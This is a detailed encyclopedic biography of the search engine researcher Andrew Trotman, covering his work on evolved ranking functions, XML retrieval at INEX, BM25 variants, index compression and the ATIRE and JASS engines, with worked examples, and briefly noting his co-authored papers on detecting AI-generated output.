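# Andrew Trotman: search engine research and papers on AI regulation

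## Education, early jobs and doctorate, to 2006

Andrew Trotman is a computer scientist listed as an associate professor at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. He works on information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents, or parts of documents, that a person needs. Many of his papers are about how search engines rank documents and how they can do it faster. Many others are about searching structured documents or finding useful links between Wikipedia articles.

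In 2023 and 2024 he also co-authored two papers on AI regulation with Alistair Knott, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others. The papers argue that AI models which generate text or images should come with a reliable way to detect their output. One way is for the company to store everything its model generates and search the store for a match, which is a search engine problem.

### Early career

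Trotman's family moved from Newcastle in the UK to Dunedin when he was ten, he said in a University of Otago staff profile (2016). He took a bachelor's degree in computer science at Otago in the 1980s, left for a year, and came back for a master's in the same subject, which he received in the 1990s.

Trotman's first papers were about computer graphics, not search. He published four with Geoff Wyvill between 1990 and 1992, all in the publication list on the University of Otago's page *Andrew Trotman*. Two are about ray tracing, a way to make a picture of a modelled scene by working out what each line of sight hits. The others are about freeform surfaces and describing motion.

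He also worked in computer animation in Dunedin, for what would become Animation Research Limited. He then worked for BioMedNet, an early British academic e-publishing venture, and later for the National Center for Biotechnology Information, a US government-funded body that asked him to work on PubMed Central, its collection of biomedical literature. He moved back to Dunedin in between these jobs, which the University of Otago profile does not date. In 1997 and 1998 he published two papers, under the pseudonym A. Witbrock, on linking electronic journals to one another, a subject close to BioMedNet's business.

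In 2002 he returned to Otago once more, for a PhD in information retrieval.

### How a search engine ranks three documents

A search engine looks up the words of a query in an inverted index, a table that lists the documents containing each word, so it doesn't have to read every document for each search. For the query "royal albatross", it looks up the list for "royal" and the list for "albatross".

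| | Text | Occurrences of query words | Occurrences ÷ length | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | royal albatross colony | 2 | 0.67 | yes |
| 2 | royal visit, royal dinner and royal wave | 3 | 0.43 | no |
| 3 | albatross chicks | 1 | 0.50 | yes |

The index entry for "royal" is ⟨1, 1⟩, ⟨2, 3⟩, which means document 1 contains the word once and document 2 contains it three times. The entry for "albatross" is ⟨1, 1⟩, ⟨3, 1⟩. Such an entry is called a postings list. All three documents contain at least one of the two words, so all are candidates, and the engine orders them with a ranking function, a formula that scores each document against the query.

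The crudest ranking function adds up the occurrences. It puts document 2 first, which does not help a reader interested in birds. Dividing this total by the document's length gives the order 1, 3, 2.

To call the second order better, somebody has to decide which documents answer the query. These decisions are called relevance judgments, and a test collection is a fixed set of documents and queries together with the judgments. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant. It is two thirds for both orders, since both contain the same three documents. Average precision also depends on the order of the documents. It is the sum of the precisions measured at each relevant document in the list, divided by the number of relevant documents in the collection. A relevant document that the engine never finds adds zero to the sum. The crude order has its relevant documents in second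 and third place, with precisions of 1/2 and 2/3, so its average precision is 0.58. The second order scores 1, the maximum.

The mean of this figure over many queries is mean average precision, and Trotman spent much of his doctorate trying to raise it.

### The plan of the doctorate

Trotman presented *An Artificial Intelligence Approach To Information Retrieval* in 2004 at the first doctoral consortium of SIGIR, the main conference in the field. His research question was how artificial intelligence techniques could improve information retrieval. Researchers would think of a new formula, implement it, and compare its output with human judgments. Trotman reasoned that thinking of a formula amounts to guessing what a person would do, although the judgments already record what people did. A program might as well start from the judgments and work back to the formula.

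The artificial intelligence he had in mind was evolutionary search, which develops solutions by trial, selection and recombination. He preferred it to neural networks because its results are symbolic, so a person can read the finished ranking function and use it on another collection. One taxonomy he cited allowed for as many as 100,000 ranking functions, too many to test one by one.

Others had already tried to evolve ranking functions, with gains of about 5% at best on plain text. Trotman thought they had given their programs too little to work with. A program that has all the evidence and operators used by an existing function can in principle find that function, and if it starts with that function, it cannot end up with anything worse. This holds for the queries used in training, but the resulting function may still do worse on new queries.

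### "Learning to Rank"

Trotman (2005), in *Learning to Rank*, carried out the larger part of this plan with genetic programming, a technique in which each candidate is a formula in the form of a tree. A familiar one multiplies a word's count in the document ($tf$) by a measure of how rare the word is, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n$ the number that contain the word:

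```
      ×
     / \
   tf   log2
          |
          ÷
         / \
        N   n
```

The program evaluates the tree once for each word of the query and ordinarily adds up the results. Each leaf could be a constant, the score so far, or one of 21 quantities available to a search engine at query time, such as document length or collection size. Each branching point could be one of the four arithmetic operations, one of two kinds of logarithm, a square root, a minimum or a maximum.

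Each run began with 100 formulas. Ninety-six were random, and the other four were established ranking functions: inner product, cosine, a probabilistic formula, and BM25, a standard function based on word frequency, word rarity and document length. The program ran the training queries through every formula and took its mean average precision as its fitness. The chance of formula $i$ being a parent was then

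$$p_i=\frac{f_i-F+\varepsilon}{\sum_j (f_j-F+\varepsilon)}$$

where $f_i$ is its fitness, $F$ the lowest fitness in that generation, and $\varepsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Subtracting $F$ matters a good deal. With three formulas at 0.20, 0.22 and 0.26, raw fitness would give them fairly similar chances of 29%, 32% and 38%. After the subtraction the chances are close to 0, 25% and 75%.

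Crossover produced 90% of the next generation. The program picked a random point in each of two parent trees and swapped the subtrees there. For example, if one parent is the tree above and the other is "count divided by document length", the swap might exchange the leaf $tf$ in the first for the whole of the second. One child then corrects for both length and rarity. The other is a bare word count, which will probably not last long. Another 5% came from mutation, which replaced one random point in a tree, and 5% were plain copies. The best formula in each generation always survived.

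Trotman also had the program discard any formula that produced a numerical error, because an earlier evolved function, by Nir Oren, contained a logarithm that was undefined for some combinations of word rarity and document length. The longest document in Oren's own collection fell within the undefined range.

The training documents were *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1987 to 1992, part of the collections of TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of shared search tests that began in 1992). Trotman trained on 47 queries and set aside another 49. He ran the experiment 13 times, for 100 generations each, and each run took a weekend on a desktop computer.

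All 13 runs beat BM25, the strongest of the four starting functions, by an average of 5.5% on the training queries and 9.2% on the queries kept aside. Only runs 5 and 13 gained more than 10% in training, and Trotman tested these two further. On the unseen *Wall Street Journal* queries they beat BM25 by 15% and 20%, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Run 5 resembles BM25 and has the same three-part structure. Run 13 has many nested logarithms and maxima, and it includes the running score, so the order of the query words can in principle affect the result.

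A program that tries thousands of formulas against 47 queries may overfit, finding one that works well only on those queries. The gains on unseen queries are evidence against this. Trotman also trained directly on the queries he had kept aside, to estimate the best score obtainable on them. This produced a gain of 16.8%, less than run 13's gain without training on them. He concluded that the searches had stopped too early to find the best formula, and that overfitting was therefore unlikely.

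That deals with the queries, but both sets of queries ran over the same newspaper. Other documents are the harder test, and there the picture is much less tidy:

| Documents | Queries | Run 5 against BM25 | Run 13 against BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, unseen queries | 49 | +15.0% | +20.5% |
| *Financial Times* | 36 | +9.9% | +23.7% |
| *Congressional Record* | 19 | −11.4% | +0.6% |
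| *Federal Register* | 8 | −12.5% | −8.5% |
| Foreign Broadcast Information Service | 25 | +23.2% | +32.9% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 36 | −5.8% | −3.8% |
| The last five together | 48 | −2.0% | +13.0% |

Run 5 loses almost all of its advantage on documents from outside the *Wall Street Journal*. Run 13 does better on other sources, but its 13% gain on the pooled documents is not statistically significant, and fewer than half of the queries improved. The 32% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a single source with 25 queries and is barely significant at the 5% level, in a study that made well over a dozen such comparisons. Trotman called gains of that size atypical.

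He also reported, correctly, that BM25 never significantly beat the evolved functions, but with only eight queries, as in the *Federal Register*, a deficit of 12.5% can easily miss significance. On a small medical collection about cystic fibrosis, both functions beat BM25 by between 4% and 5%, and the old inner product formula beat it by slightly more. He concluded that it was not yet reasonable to recommend run 13 as a replacement for BM25.

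The paper's title has since become the name of a much larger family of methods. *Learning Ranking Functions For Information Retrieval Using Layered Multi-Population Genetic Programming* (2017) uses "learning to rank" for any supervised method that learns a ranking function from judgments or records of users' clicks, including RankNet and Ranking SVM.

### Weighting the parts of a document

The doctorate's other main experiment left the ranking functions alone and changed what they counted. A word in a headline presumably tells more about an article than the same word far down in the text. Trotman, in *Choosing Document Structure Weights*, also from 2005, therefore replaced the plain word count with a weighted one,

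$$tf'=\sum_p C_p \times tf_p$$

where $tf_p$ is the number of times the word occurs in part $p$ of the document and $C_p$ is the weight of that part. Researchers had proposed such weights since 1993 without a systematic way to choose them, and Trotman noted in his 2004 plan that the question kept coming up at INEX, a shared international test of systems that search structured documents.

He used a genetic algorithm, which evolves lists of numbers, whereas genetic programming evolves formulas. Each list held 20 weights between 0 and 1, one for each part of a *Wall Street Journal* article. On unseen queries, the best weights improved inner product by 4.7% and the probabilistic formula by 6.7%, both significant at the 1% level, but made BM25 0.3% worse.

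Trotman identified BM25's handling of repeated words as a likely reason. In a document of average length, a word that occurs once contributes a factor of 1, and repeating it never raises that factor above 2.2, so changing the count has little effect. Even without weights, BM25 scored well above the other two functions with weights.

The algorithm learned different weights for the two formulas. For inner product, the headline got 0.49, the leading paragraph 0.30 and the main text 0.17, which is the order one would expect. For the probabilistic formula the order was reversed, with the main text at almost 1. When Trotman exchanged the two sets of weights, performance fell by 3.9% for inner product and 7.4% for the probabilistic formula. The weights reflect more than how much a headline matters, because they also compensate for the quirks of a particular formula. Trotman suspected that this is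 partly why people are so bad at choosing them by hand.

In the 2004 plan, Trotman reported larger gains, of about 15% for BM25 and 30% for inner product, when the algorithm learned separate weights for each query. But the algorithm had access to the correct answers for each query, so these figures show how much improvement was possible, and a real engine would have to find the weights some other way. He suggested relevance feedback, where the user marks a first batch of results and the engine searches again. He also proposed evolving a thesaurus and rules for reducing words to their stems.

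Trotman's publication list has no entry for the thesis, so the plan and the two 2005 papers are the best guide to its contents. He submitted it in 2006, just as Otago's software engineering lecturer resigned. The department wanted someone with industry experience and a research record, and Trotman got the job.

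## XML retrieval and tests of ranking functions, 2003 to 2014

Trotman's first papers at INEX, the Initiative for the Evaluation of XML Retrieval, date from 2003, when he was a doctoral student. XML is a format that uses tags to mark the parts of a document, such as its title, sections and paragraphs, so a program can tell them apart. The systems at INEX could return any of these parts, called elements, which helps when one paragraph of a long article answers a question.

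It also makes the results hard to judge. From 2002 to 2004 the test collection consisted of 12,107 computing articles, and an average article had 1,532 nested nodes in its XML tree. If a paragraph answers the query, the section and the article that contain it also answer it, in a sense. Judges therefore had to decide both whether an element was relevant and whether it was the right size.

### NEXI

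INEX had two kinds of query. Content-only queries were plain words, and content-and-structure queries also specified which elements to search and return. In 2003, INEX used an extended version of XPath, a standard language for selecting parts of an XML document, for the second kind. Researchers in the field wrote the queries, and 63% of their structured queries contained errors. In *The Simplest Query Language That Could Possibly Work* (2003), O'Keefe and Trotman called the language too complicated for INEX participants, "let alone anyone else".

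An INEX working group that included Trotman asked for something that still looked like XPath but did much less. The result was the language that Trotman and Sigurbjörnsson, in *Narrowed Extended XPath I (NEXI)* (2004), defined. XPath can specify that one element is the direct child of another. NEXI has only the looser relation "somewhere inside", written `//`, so the user does not need to know how many levels lie in between. One of their examples is:

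```
//article[.//fm//yr >= 1998]//sec[about(.//p, "virtual reality")]
```

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `//article` | Start with any article. |
| `[.//fm//yr >= 1998]` | Look for a year of 1998 or later in its front matter. The dot stands for the article. |
| `//sec` | Go to the sections inside it. This is the last path outside the brackets, so sections are what the user wants back. |
| `[about(.//p, "virtual reality")]` | Look for paragraphs about virtual reality. The dot now stands for the section. |

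The `about` clause makes this a search query rather than a database query, because no exact rule determines what satisfies it. A paragraph can match without containing either word. Under the strict reading of NEXI, the engine must still return sections, but the loose reading treats the request for sections as a hint, so the engine can return a paragraph or a whole article if it meets the user's need.

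The error rate fell to 12% in 2004. Trotman and Sigurbjörnsson (2004) credited both NEXI and its tools, including a query-checking web page that received 635 visits, so the drop can't be attributed to the simpler syntax alone. They also found NEXI too limited for question answering.

### Do structural hints help?

Surely a user who tells the engine where to look will get better results. Trotman and Lalmas, in *Why Structural Hints in Queries do not Help XML-Retrieval* (2006), tested this with queries from INEX 2005. Participants first wrote a plain query, and if the results were inadequate they added structure to it. This produced 19 topics with both versions. Research groups then ran both through their own engines in two tasks, "Thorough", where results could overlap, and "Focused", where they could not. The best runs scored as follows on the standard INEX precision measure:

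| Task | Words only | With structure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.108 | 0.119 | 10.1% |
| Thorough | 0.080 | 0.087 | 7.8% |

Neither gain was significant at the 5% level. Structure helped five of the ten groups in the Focused task and nine of the fourteen in the Thorough task.

Trotman and Lalmas thought users were asking for the wrong kinds of element. Six queries asked for whole articles, but the relevant elements were mostly sections for three of them and mostly paragraphs for the other three. Nine queries asked for sections, but sections were the most common relevant element for only three of them. Whatever the user requested, the answers were in the same few kinds of element, mainly paragraphs and sections. If the kinds of element that hold answers depend on the collection and not on the query, a search engine can learn them once, and the user's hint about where to look adds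 little.

The paper's title is too strong for a test of only 19 queries. A test that small can easily miss a real gain of 10%, and the best score did rise in both tasks. Sauvagnat, Boughanem and Chrisment also worked within INEX, and in *Why Using Structural Hints in XML Retrieval?* (2006) they reported that hints clearly improved performance. Jaap Kamps, Sigurbjörnsson and colleagues had reported in *Structured Queries in XML Retrieval* (2005) that structure helped near the top of the results. Trotman and Lalmas looked for the same effect but found no significant difference. They have stronger evidence that people are bad at naming the right element than that hints are useless.

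### How far the judges agreed

All of these scores depend on human judgments, which INEX participants made unpaid, alongside their other work. *Sound and Complete Relevance Assessment for XML Retrieval* (2008), by Piwowarski, Trotman and Lalmas, describes five years of attempts to make the task manageable and the results reliable.

In 2003 and 2004 judges gave each XML element two grades from 0 to 3, for how fully it covered the topic and how closely it kept to the topic. By 2004 the judging software enforced eight consistency rules. A judge who marked one paragraph as relevant could then have to grade the section around it, followed by every other paragraph in that section. Judging a single topic took 21 hours in 2003.

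INEX measured agreement between two judges by dividing the number of items both marked relevant by the number at least one marked relevant. If each judge marks two elements and they have one in common, the agreement is 1/3. In 2004, agreement on the exact grades of elements was only 0.16. For whole documents it was 0.27, compared with 0.33 in one TREC study and 0.42 to 0.49 in another.

From 2005 the judges highlighted relevant text, and the software calculated how much of each element they had highlighted. They still graded coverage by hand that year, but INEX dropped this step in 2006.

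| INEX | What judges did | Hours per topic | Topics judged twice | Agreement on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Two grades per element | 13.5 (estimate) | 12 | 0.27 |
| 2005 | Highlighting and one grade | 11 | 5 | 0.39 |
| 2006 | Highlighting only | 7 | 15 | 0.57 |

Highlighting probably explains much of the improvement, but not all. INEX switched in 2006 from computing articles to Wikipedia articles, which are shorter and easier for a layperson to judge, and the 2005 figure comes from five topics. Agreement about the exact text stayed low, averaging 0.31 in 2006 when measured by characters. On one topic the first judge highlighted about 90,000 characters and the second about 9,000, and their agreement was 0.06.

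This matters less when the aim is to compare systems. In *IR Evaluation Using Multiple Assessors per Topic* (2007), Trotman and Jenkinson used three to five assessors on each of 15 topics. The resulting ranking of systems correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from single assessors.

Piwowarski and colleagues examined a different weakness. Judges read only about 500 documents per topic, the ones the competing engines had ranked highest, so a new engine might find good documents that nobody had judged. To simulate this, the researchers removed all of one group's results before choosing the 500, then scored that group again. The order of two runs changed significantly in less than 1% of pairs, but in 2006 about a third of the runs got a significantly different score. The judgments were therefore much better for ranking systems against each other than for measuring how good each one was.

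Only 36% of the highlighted passages in 2005, and 45% in 2006, coincided with an XML element, because people marked the text they found useful and mostly ignored the tags. This was awkward for a project about retrieving elements. Trotman and Shlomo Geva proposed letting systems return passages too, and INEX tried this in 2007.

### Organising work

Trotman helped run INEX for most of its existence. His page at the University of Otago lists him as an organiser of its query topics from 2004, project leader in 2007 with Norbert Fuhr and Mounia Lalmas, and chair from 2008 to 2010 with Geva and Kamps. INEX also had a track on finding links between Wikipedia articles, the subject of a 2011 paper he wrote with Alistair Knott and a third author. From 2010 to 2013 he was secretary of SIGIR, the research society that runs the conference of the same name. He and Geva were general chairs of the 2014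 conference, held on the Gold Coast in Australia.

### BM25

In 2009 the best run in one INEX task made no use of structure in its ranking, as Trotman and Keeler, in *Ad Hoc IR* (2011), pointed out. That left the old problem of ranking by words alone, where BM25 was still the function to beat. The version in ATIRE, a search engine from Trotman's group, gives document $d$ this score for query $q$:

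$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{n_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{avg}}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $N$ is again the number of documents, $n_t$ the number containing the word, and $tf_{t,d}$ the word's count in this document. $L_d$ is the document's length in words and $L_{avg}$ the average length. The other two symbols, $k_1$ and $b$, are settings. A higher $k_1$ gives more weight to repeated words, and $b$, between 0 and 1, controls how much a long document's score is reduced for its length.

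Take the three documents from the "royal albatross" example, with $k_1=1.1$ and $b=0.3$. Document 2 has seven words, against an average of four, and contains "royal" three times. Two of the three documents contain that word, so the first factor is $\log(3/2)=0.405$, using natural logarithms. The second is

$$\frac{2.1\times 3}{1.1\,(0.7+0.3\times 7/4)+3}=\frac{6.3}{4.35}=1.45$$

and the score is 0.405 × 1.45 = 0.59. Document 1 scores 0.84, because it contains both words, and document 3 scores 0.44. The royal dinner still comes ahead of the albatross chicks. Setting $b$ to 1 penalises length more heavily and reverses these two, which gives the perfect order. A comparison of ranking functions can therefore turn on who has tuned the settings better.

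The original BM25 has a different first factor, which turns negative when a word occurs in more than half the documents, as both query words do here. A document containing neither word would then outrank all three.

### "Not much room for improvement"

By 2011 it was unclear whether ranking functions were still improving. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated results from papers published from 1998 to 2008 in *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009). Many of those papers reported significant improvements, but scores on the TREC ad hoc collections, where a search engine answers new queries over a fixed set of documents, had not risen overall.

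Trotman and Keeler proposed as an explanation that BM25 already performed about as well as a person. They first found that it put at least one relevant document in the top ten results for more than 96% of queries on the Wikipedia collections, 88% on the computing articles and 84% on TREC.

Trotman and Keeler then compared BM25 with people, using topics that two people had judged. They treated the second judge's relevant documents as a list of search results and scored it against the first judge's decisions. Because the second judge had not ranked the documents, they shuffled the list 10,000 times per topic and averaged the scores. BM25's score often fell between those of the best and worst possible orders, and sometimes beat the average. At TREC 4 the people did far better than BM25. Trotman and Keeler attributed this to the way TREC had chosen documents for the second judges, and noted that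 runs with human help had scored about the same there as fully automatic ones.

The human standard in this comparison is low because two judges often agree on half the relevant documents or fewer. The second judge therefore scores poorly against the first, and an engine can match that score without being very good. Trotman and Keeler also had only five topics from INEX 2004 and four from 2005, so finding no significant difference proves little. They conceded that the test was of questionable use with so few topics.

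Lalmas co-wrote a paper the same year that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Limits of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Cummins, Lalmas and O'Riordan looked for the highest scores that systems of this type could reach on TREC data, and found much room for improvement in how they weight words and reformulate queries. Both results can be true, because a system may agree with a judge more closely than another person would and still have room to improve. Trotman had given a talk in 2010 titled *The real reason that Search Engines are fast but not very accurate*.

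### Nine ranking functions

Trotman, Puurula and Burgess, in *Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined* (2014), put the question of progress to a more direct test. They implemented nine functions in ATIRE, most of them with published claims to beat BM25 or an older language model. They tuned each one on 68 queries over 2.7 million Wikipedia articles, using particle swarm optimisation, a method that moves many candidate settings step by step towards the best ones so far. Then they ran the tuned functions on 52 new queries over the same articles. The scores are mean average precision:

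| Function | Main idea | Tuning queries | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | The baseline | 0.350 | 0.346 |
| BM25L | Penalises long documents less | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| BM25+ | Guarantees some credit for any matching word | 0.354 | 0.356 |
| BM25-adpt | Works out a separate $k_1$ for each word | 0.348 | 0.343 |
| BM25T | Does the same by another method | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| $TF_{l\circ\delta\circ p}\times IDF$ | Uses logarithms to limit credit for repetition | 0.354 | 0.355 |
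| LM-DS | Language model: how probable is the query, given the document's words? | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| LM-PYP | Language model with reduced word counts | 0.344 | 0.343 |
| LM-PYP-TFIDF | The same, with counts weighted by rarity | 0.341 | 0.334 |

BM25T ranked seventh on the tuning queries and first on the new ones, where it beat plain BM25 by 2.9%. The differences are so small that the order means little. On nine older TREC collections, BM25-adpt came first on five. Plain BM25 came first on one of the others and missed first place on another by 0.0001.

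Other parts of the engine mattered more. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the engine assumes that its top results are relevant, adds typical words from them to the query, and searches again. This raised plain BM25 from 0.346 to 0.365 on the new queries but made all three language models worse. Adding a very simple stemmer, which strips a final "s", raised BM25 further to 0.384, a total gain of 11%. More aggressive stemmers made results worse, as did removing common words such as "the".

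The comparison may have put the language models at a disadvantage, because one person implemented everything in an engine designed for BM25. Trotman and colleagues also thought it likely that they had not found the best settings. The paper won the best paper award at the 2014 Australasian Document Computing Symposium. Other researchers later repeated the comparison of BM25 variants in Lucene, a widely used search library, and also found that the choice of variant made little difference.

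All nine functions use much the same evidence, mainly word counts and document lengths. They produce a first list, which a second program can then reorder, but the 2014 study did not test that second stage. Neural rankers are often used for the reordering, and they can connect a query about albatrosses with a document about seabirds. Early results were poor. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied five neural models to strong first lists and found a significant improvement from only one. The best published scores on their test collection were then ten years old. Later rankers, built on large pretrained language models such as BERT, have beaten BM25 by much wider margins than any in the table above. The 2014 finding about BM25 and its variants still stands, but the title of the 2011 paper now looks wrong.

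## Making search engines faster, 2003 to 2023

Two search engines can produce the same ranking at very different speeds. Much of the difference comes from their postings lists, which record the documents each word occurs in. A common word's list may cover millions of documents. For each query containing that word, the engine has to fetch the list from disk or memory, which is faster if the list is smaller, and then work through at least part of it.

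### Compression

Search engines usually store the gaps between document numbers, because gaps are smaller numbers. Suppose "albatross" occurs in six documents:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document number | 70,000 | 70,004 | 70,005 | 70,140 | 70,142 | 70,150 |
| Gap | 70,000 | 4 | 1 | 135 | 2 | 8 |
| Bytes needed for the gap | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The document numbers take up 24 bytes as ordinary 32-bit integers. Variable byte coding, a simple compression method, stores seven bits of a number in each byte and uses the eighth bit to mark where the number ends. Numbers up to 127 need one byte, and numbers up to 16,383 need two. This shrinks the document numbers to 18 bytes and the gaps to 9. The engine gets the document numbers back by adding up the gaps.

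Decompression takes time too, so the smallest list is not always the fastest to use. Trotman made this point in *Compressing Inverted Files* (2003), where he compared five compression methods by file size and by the time needed to find, read and decompress a list. If a disk delivers data in sectors of 512 bytes, a list of 128 four-byte numbers already fits in one sector, so compressing it adds decompression time without reducing the amount read from disk.

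Trotman introduced his own method, QMX, in 2014. It uses SIMD instructions, which let a processor apply one operation to several numbers at once. QMX packs as many gaps as possible into a 128-bit block, giving each gap the same width. If the largest gap needs eight bits, 16 gaps fit, and if it needs four, 32 fit. A separate byte records the width and the number of successive blocks that use it.

Trotman found that QMX decoded faster than SIMD BP-128, until then the fastest method, and took up less space. But when Harlan, Trotman and Liesaputra repeated the comparison inside two working engines in *Insights into the Efficiency of Open-Source Score-at-a-Time Search Engines* (2026), they found little difference between the methods. They suggested that newer processors and better compilers might explain this. Lin and Trotman had found in 2017 that an engine with its whole index in memory could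 be faster without compression, although the index then took up far more space.

### ATIRE

In *Towards an Efficient and Effective Search Engine* (2012), Trotman, Jia and Crane described ATIRE, the open-source engine they had built at Otago as a fast baseline for their own research. Most engines sort a word's postings list by document number and store beside each number how often the word occurs in that document. ATIRE instead puts the documents with the highest counts first.

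ATIRE can also store scores instead of counts. A word's contribution to a document's BM25 score does not depend on the rest of the query, so ATIRE can calculate it while building the index and round it to a whole number from 0 to 255, which fits in one byte. ATIRE groups documents with the same score and stores the score once per group. For a word that occurs in a million documents, it stores at most 1,000,255 numbers, while the usual layout needs two million.

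During a query, ATIRE keeps a running total for each document in the collection. Setting millions of totals to zero before every query would be slow, so ATIRE divides them into rows and clears each row only when the query first reaches it. ATIRE stores no word positions, so it can't search for exact phrases. Trotman and colleagues argued that a document containing a phrase many times also contains its words many times and would rank highly anyway, though they conceded that this fails for the band "The Who".

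To build an index, ATIRE processes many documents in parallel, and it manages its own memory. The memory manager reduced the time for 2.7 million Wikipedia articles from 14 minutes 18 seconds to 10 minutes 37 seconds. The paper calls this a third, but it is about a quarter. Results for other collections were:

| Collection | Documents indexed | Indexing time | Index size | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
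| TREC disks 4 and 5 | 0.56 million | 2 min | 238 MB | 0.008 s |
| ClueWeb09, category B | 50 million | 4 h 10 min | 31 GB | 11.9 s |
| ClueWeb09, category A | 151 million | 20 h 3 min | 75 GB | 30.7 s |

The last collection has 504 million web pages, but ATIRE discarded the 70% most likely to be spam. One machine could therefore index a large part of the web in a day, but searches took about half a minute, which is far too long to wait for results. These searches used a single thread and none of the shortcuts the group had developed for skipping parts of the lists.

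### Score-at-a-time search

ATIRE normally handled one query word at a time. Grouping documents by score also allows a score-at-a-time approach, which Anh, de Kretser and Moffat had proposed in 2001. The engine collects the groups for all the query words and processes them from the highest score down, whichever word they belong to. If it runs out of time, it has already counted the largest contributions.

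Lin and Trotman, in *Anytime Ranking for Impact-Ordered Indexes* (2015), built a small engine called JASS on this principle. It used indexes made by ATIRE, with scores rounded by the formula

$$i=\left\lfloor\frac{w-w_{min}}{w_{max}-w_{min}}\times 2^{b}\right\rfloor$$

where $w$ is the exact score, $w_{min}$ and $w_{max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the index, and $b$ is the number of bits, here 8. If scores run from 0 to 10, then 3.70 and 3.71 both become 94, and the engine can no longer tell them apart. Earlier work by Crane, Trotman and O'Keefe had found that rounding to eight bits made no detectable difference to the quality of results.

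For the query "royal albatross", JASS might process these groups, shown here with small scores:

| Word | Score | Documents | Postings so far | Top three so far, with totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| albatross | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 (9) |
| royal | 8 | 2, 5 | 3 | 4 (9), 2 (8), 5 (8) |
| albatross | 6 | 1, 3 | 5 | 4 (9), 2 (8), 5 (8) |
| royal | 5 | 1, 6, 7 | 8 | 1 (11), 4 (9), 2 (8) |
| albatross | 2 | 2, 8, 9 | 11 | 1 (11), 2 (10), 4 (9) |

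With a limit of five postings, the engine does less than half the work but misses the best document, Document 1. That document scores fairly well on both words but is not top for either, and early stopping puts such documents at the greatest disadvantage. With a limit of eight, the engine finds the right three documents but swaps the second and third. A limit of seven gives the same result as five, because JASS never processes part of a group.

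JASS counts postings because checking the clock after every group would itself take too long. Lin and Trotman used ten queries to work out how many postings fit into a given time. On ClueWeb09, a query took about 12 milliseconds plus 0.00002 milliseconds per posting, so a budget of 100 milliseconds allows

$$\frac{100-12}{0.00002}=4.4\text{ million postings}$$

They tested this on ClueWeb09 and ClueWeb12, using about 50 million web pages from each. They measured quality with NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and weights relevant documents more heavily near the top.

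| Time budget | ClueWeb09: average time | Change in quality | ClueWeb12: average time | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 ms | – | 291 ms | – |
| 200 ms | 88 ms | −0.4% | 122 ms | −8.1% |
| 100 ms | 60 ms | −2.0% | 80 ms | −11% |
| 50 ms | 37 ms | −8.7% | 48 ms | −12% |
| 25 ms | 22 ms | −15% | 25 ms | −36% |

JASS kept closely to its time budgets. Even with a budget of 25 milliseconds, its worst overrun on either collection was 2.3 milliseconds. According to the abstract, tight limits reduce quality only slightly, which is true for ClueWeb09 down to about 100 milliseconds. On ClueWeb12, every budget caused a statistically significant loss of quality. Lin and Trotman suggested a simple rule of stopping once the number of postings processed reaches 10% of the number of documents in the collection.

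### eBay

The 2015 paper lists eBay as Trotman's employer. According to the University of Otago profile, the company approached him while he was chairing a session on search engine efficiency at a SIGIR conference. He said eBay had seen that its profits rose with the rate of successful searches, and that it could either get more computers or find people to make the engine more efficient. Trotman closed his lab in Dunedin and spent nearly a year and a half in Silicon Valley with eBay's "Search Back End" group, working on faster indexing and searching. He was back at Otago by October 2016.

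In one of these projects, Konow and a team that included Trotman improved the efficiency of eBay's search engine by more than 25%, as they reported in *Faster E-commerce Search*. They used document reordering, which gives similar documents neighbouring numbers. If the six albatross documents had consecutive numbers, every gap after the first would be 1.

In August 2017 Trotman co-organised the first SIGIR workshop on e-commerce, in Tokyo. *SIGIR 2017 Workshop on eCommerce (ECOM17)*, by the organisers (Degenhardt, Kallumadi et al., 2017), states that academic researchers had paid little attention to e-commerce search, although sites such as eBay, Amazon and Alibaba depend on it. Trotman presented *The Architecture of eBay Search* at the workshop with Jon Degenhardt of eBay and Surya Kallumadi, and he helped organise the workshop again in 2018 and 2019.

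The 2019 workshop had a data challenge on results sorted by something other than relevance, such as price. If a shopper searches for a phone and sorts by price, the cheapest matches may all be phone cases. Because price sets the order, the engine can't move the cases down the list and has to decide which items to leave out. Trotman returned to the problem in a 2022 paper with Vaughan Kitchen on how to measure the quality of such results.

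When he returned from eBay, Trotman told the University of Otago that he wanted to index 25 terabytes or more on a machine people could buy and take home. There is no evidence that he has done it. His publication list, which runs to 2023, has no title about such an index. The largest collection in his 2026 study with Harlan and Liesaputra is about 400 gigabytes, smaller than the 1.9-terabyte collection that ATIRE indexed in 2012.

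### Two methods compared

Most search engines work document-at-a-time. They keep postings lists in order of document number and finish scoring one document before moving to the next. They save time by skipping documents that cannot score high enough to be in the results. Suppose the user of the "royal albatross" engine wants only the best result. Document 1 scores 11. "Royal" can contribute at most 8 and "albatross" at most 9, so no document with only one of the words can beat that score. The engine needs to score document 2, which contains both, and can skip documents 3 to 9.

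WAND, a widely used document-at-a-time method, skips in roughly this way. Block-Max WAND, or BMW, also records the highest score in each block of postings, which allows more skipping. *A Comparison of Document-at-a-Time and Score-at-a-Time Query Evaluation* (2017), by Crane, Culpepper, Trotman and two others, tested both against JASS. The team included advocates of each approach. All three programs were in C++ and used the same ATIRE index, rounded scores and compression. The times below, in milliseconds, are for finding the top 1,000 documents exactly, so JASS did not stop early.

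| Collection | Documents | WAND: mean / median | BMW: mean / median | JASS: mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
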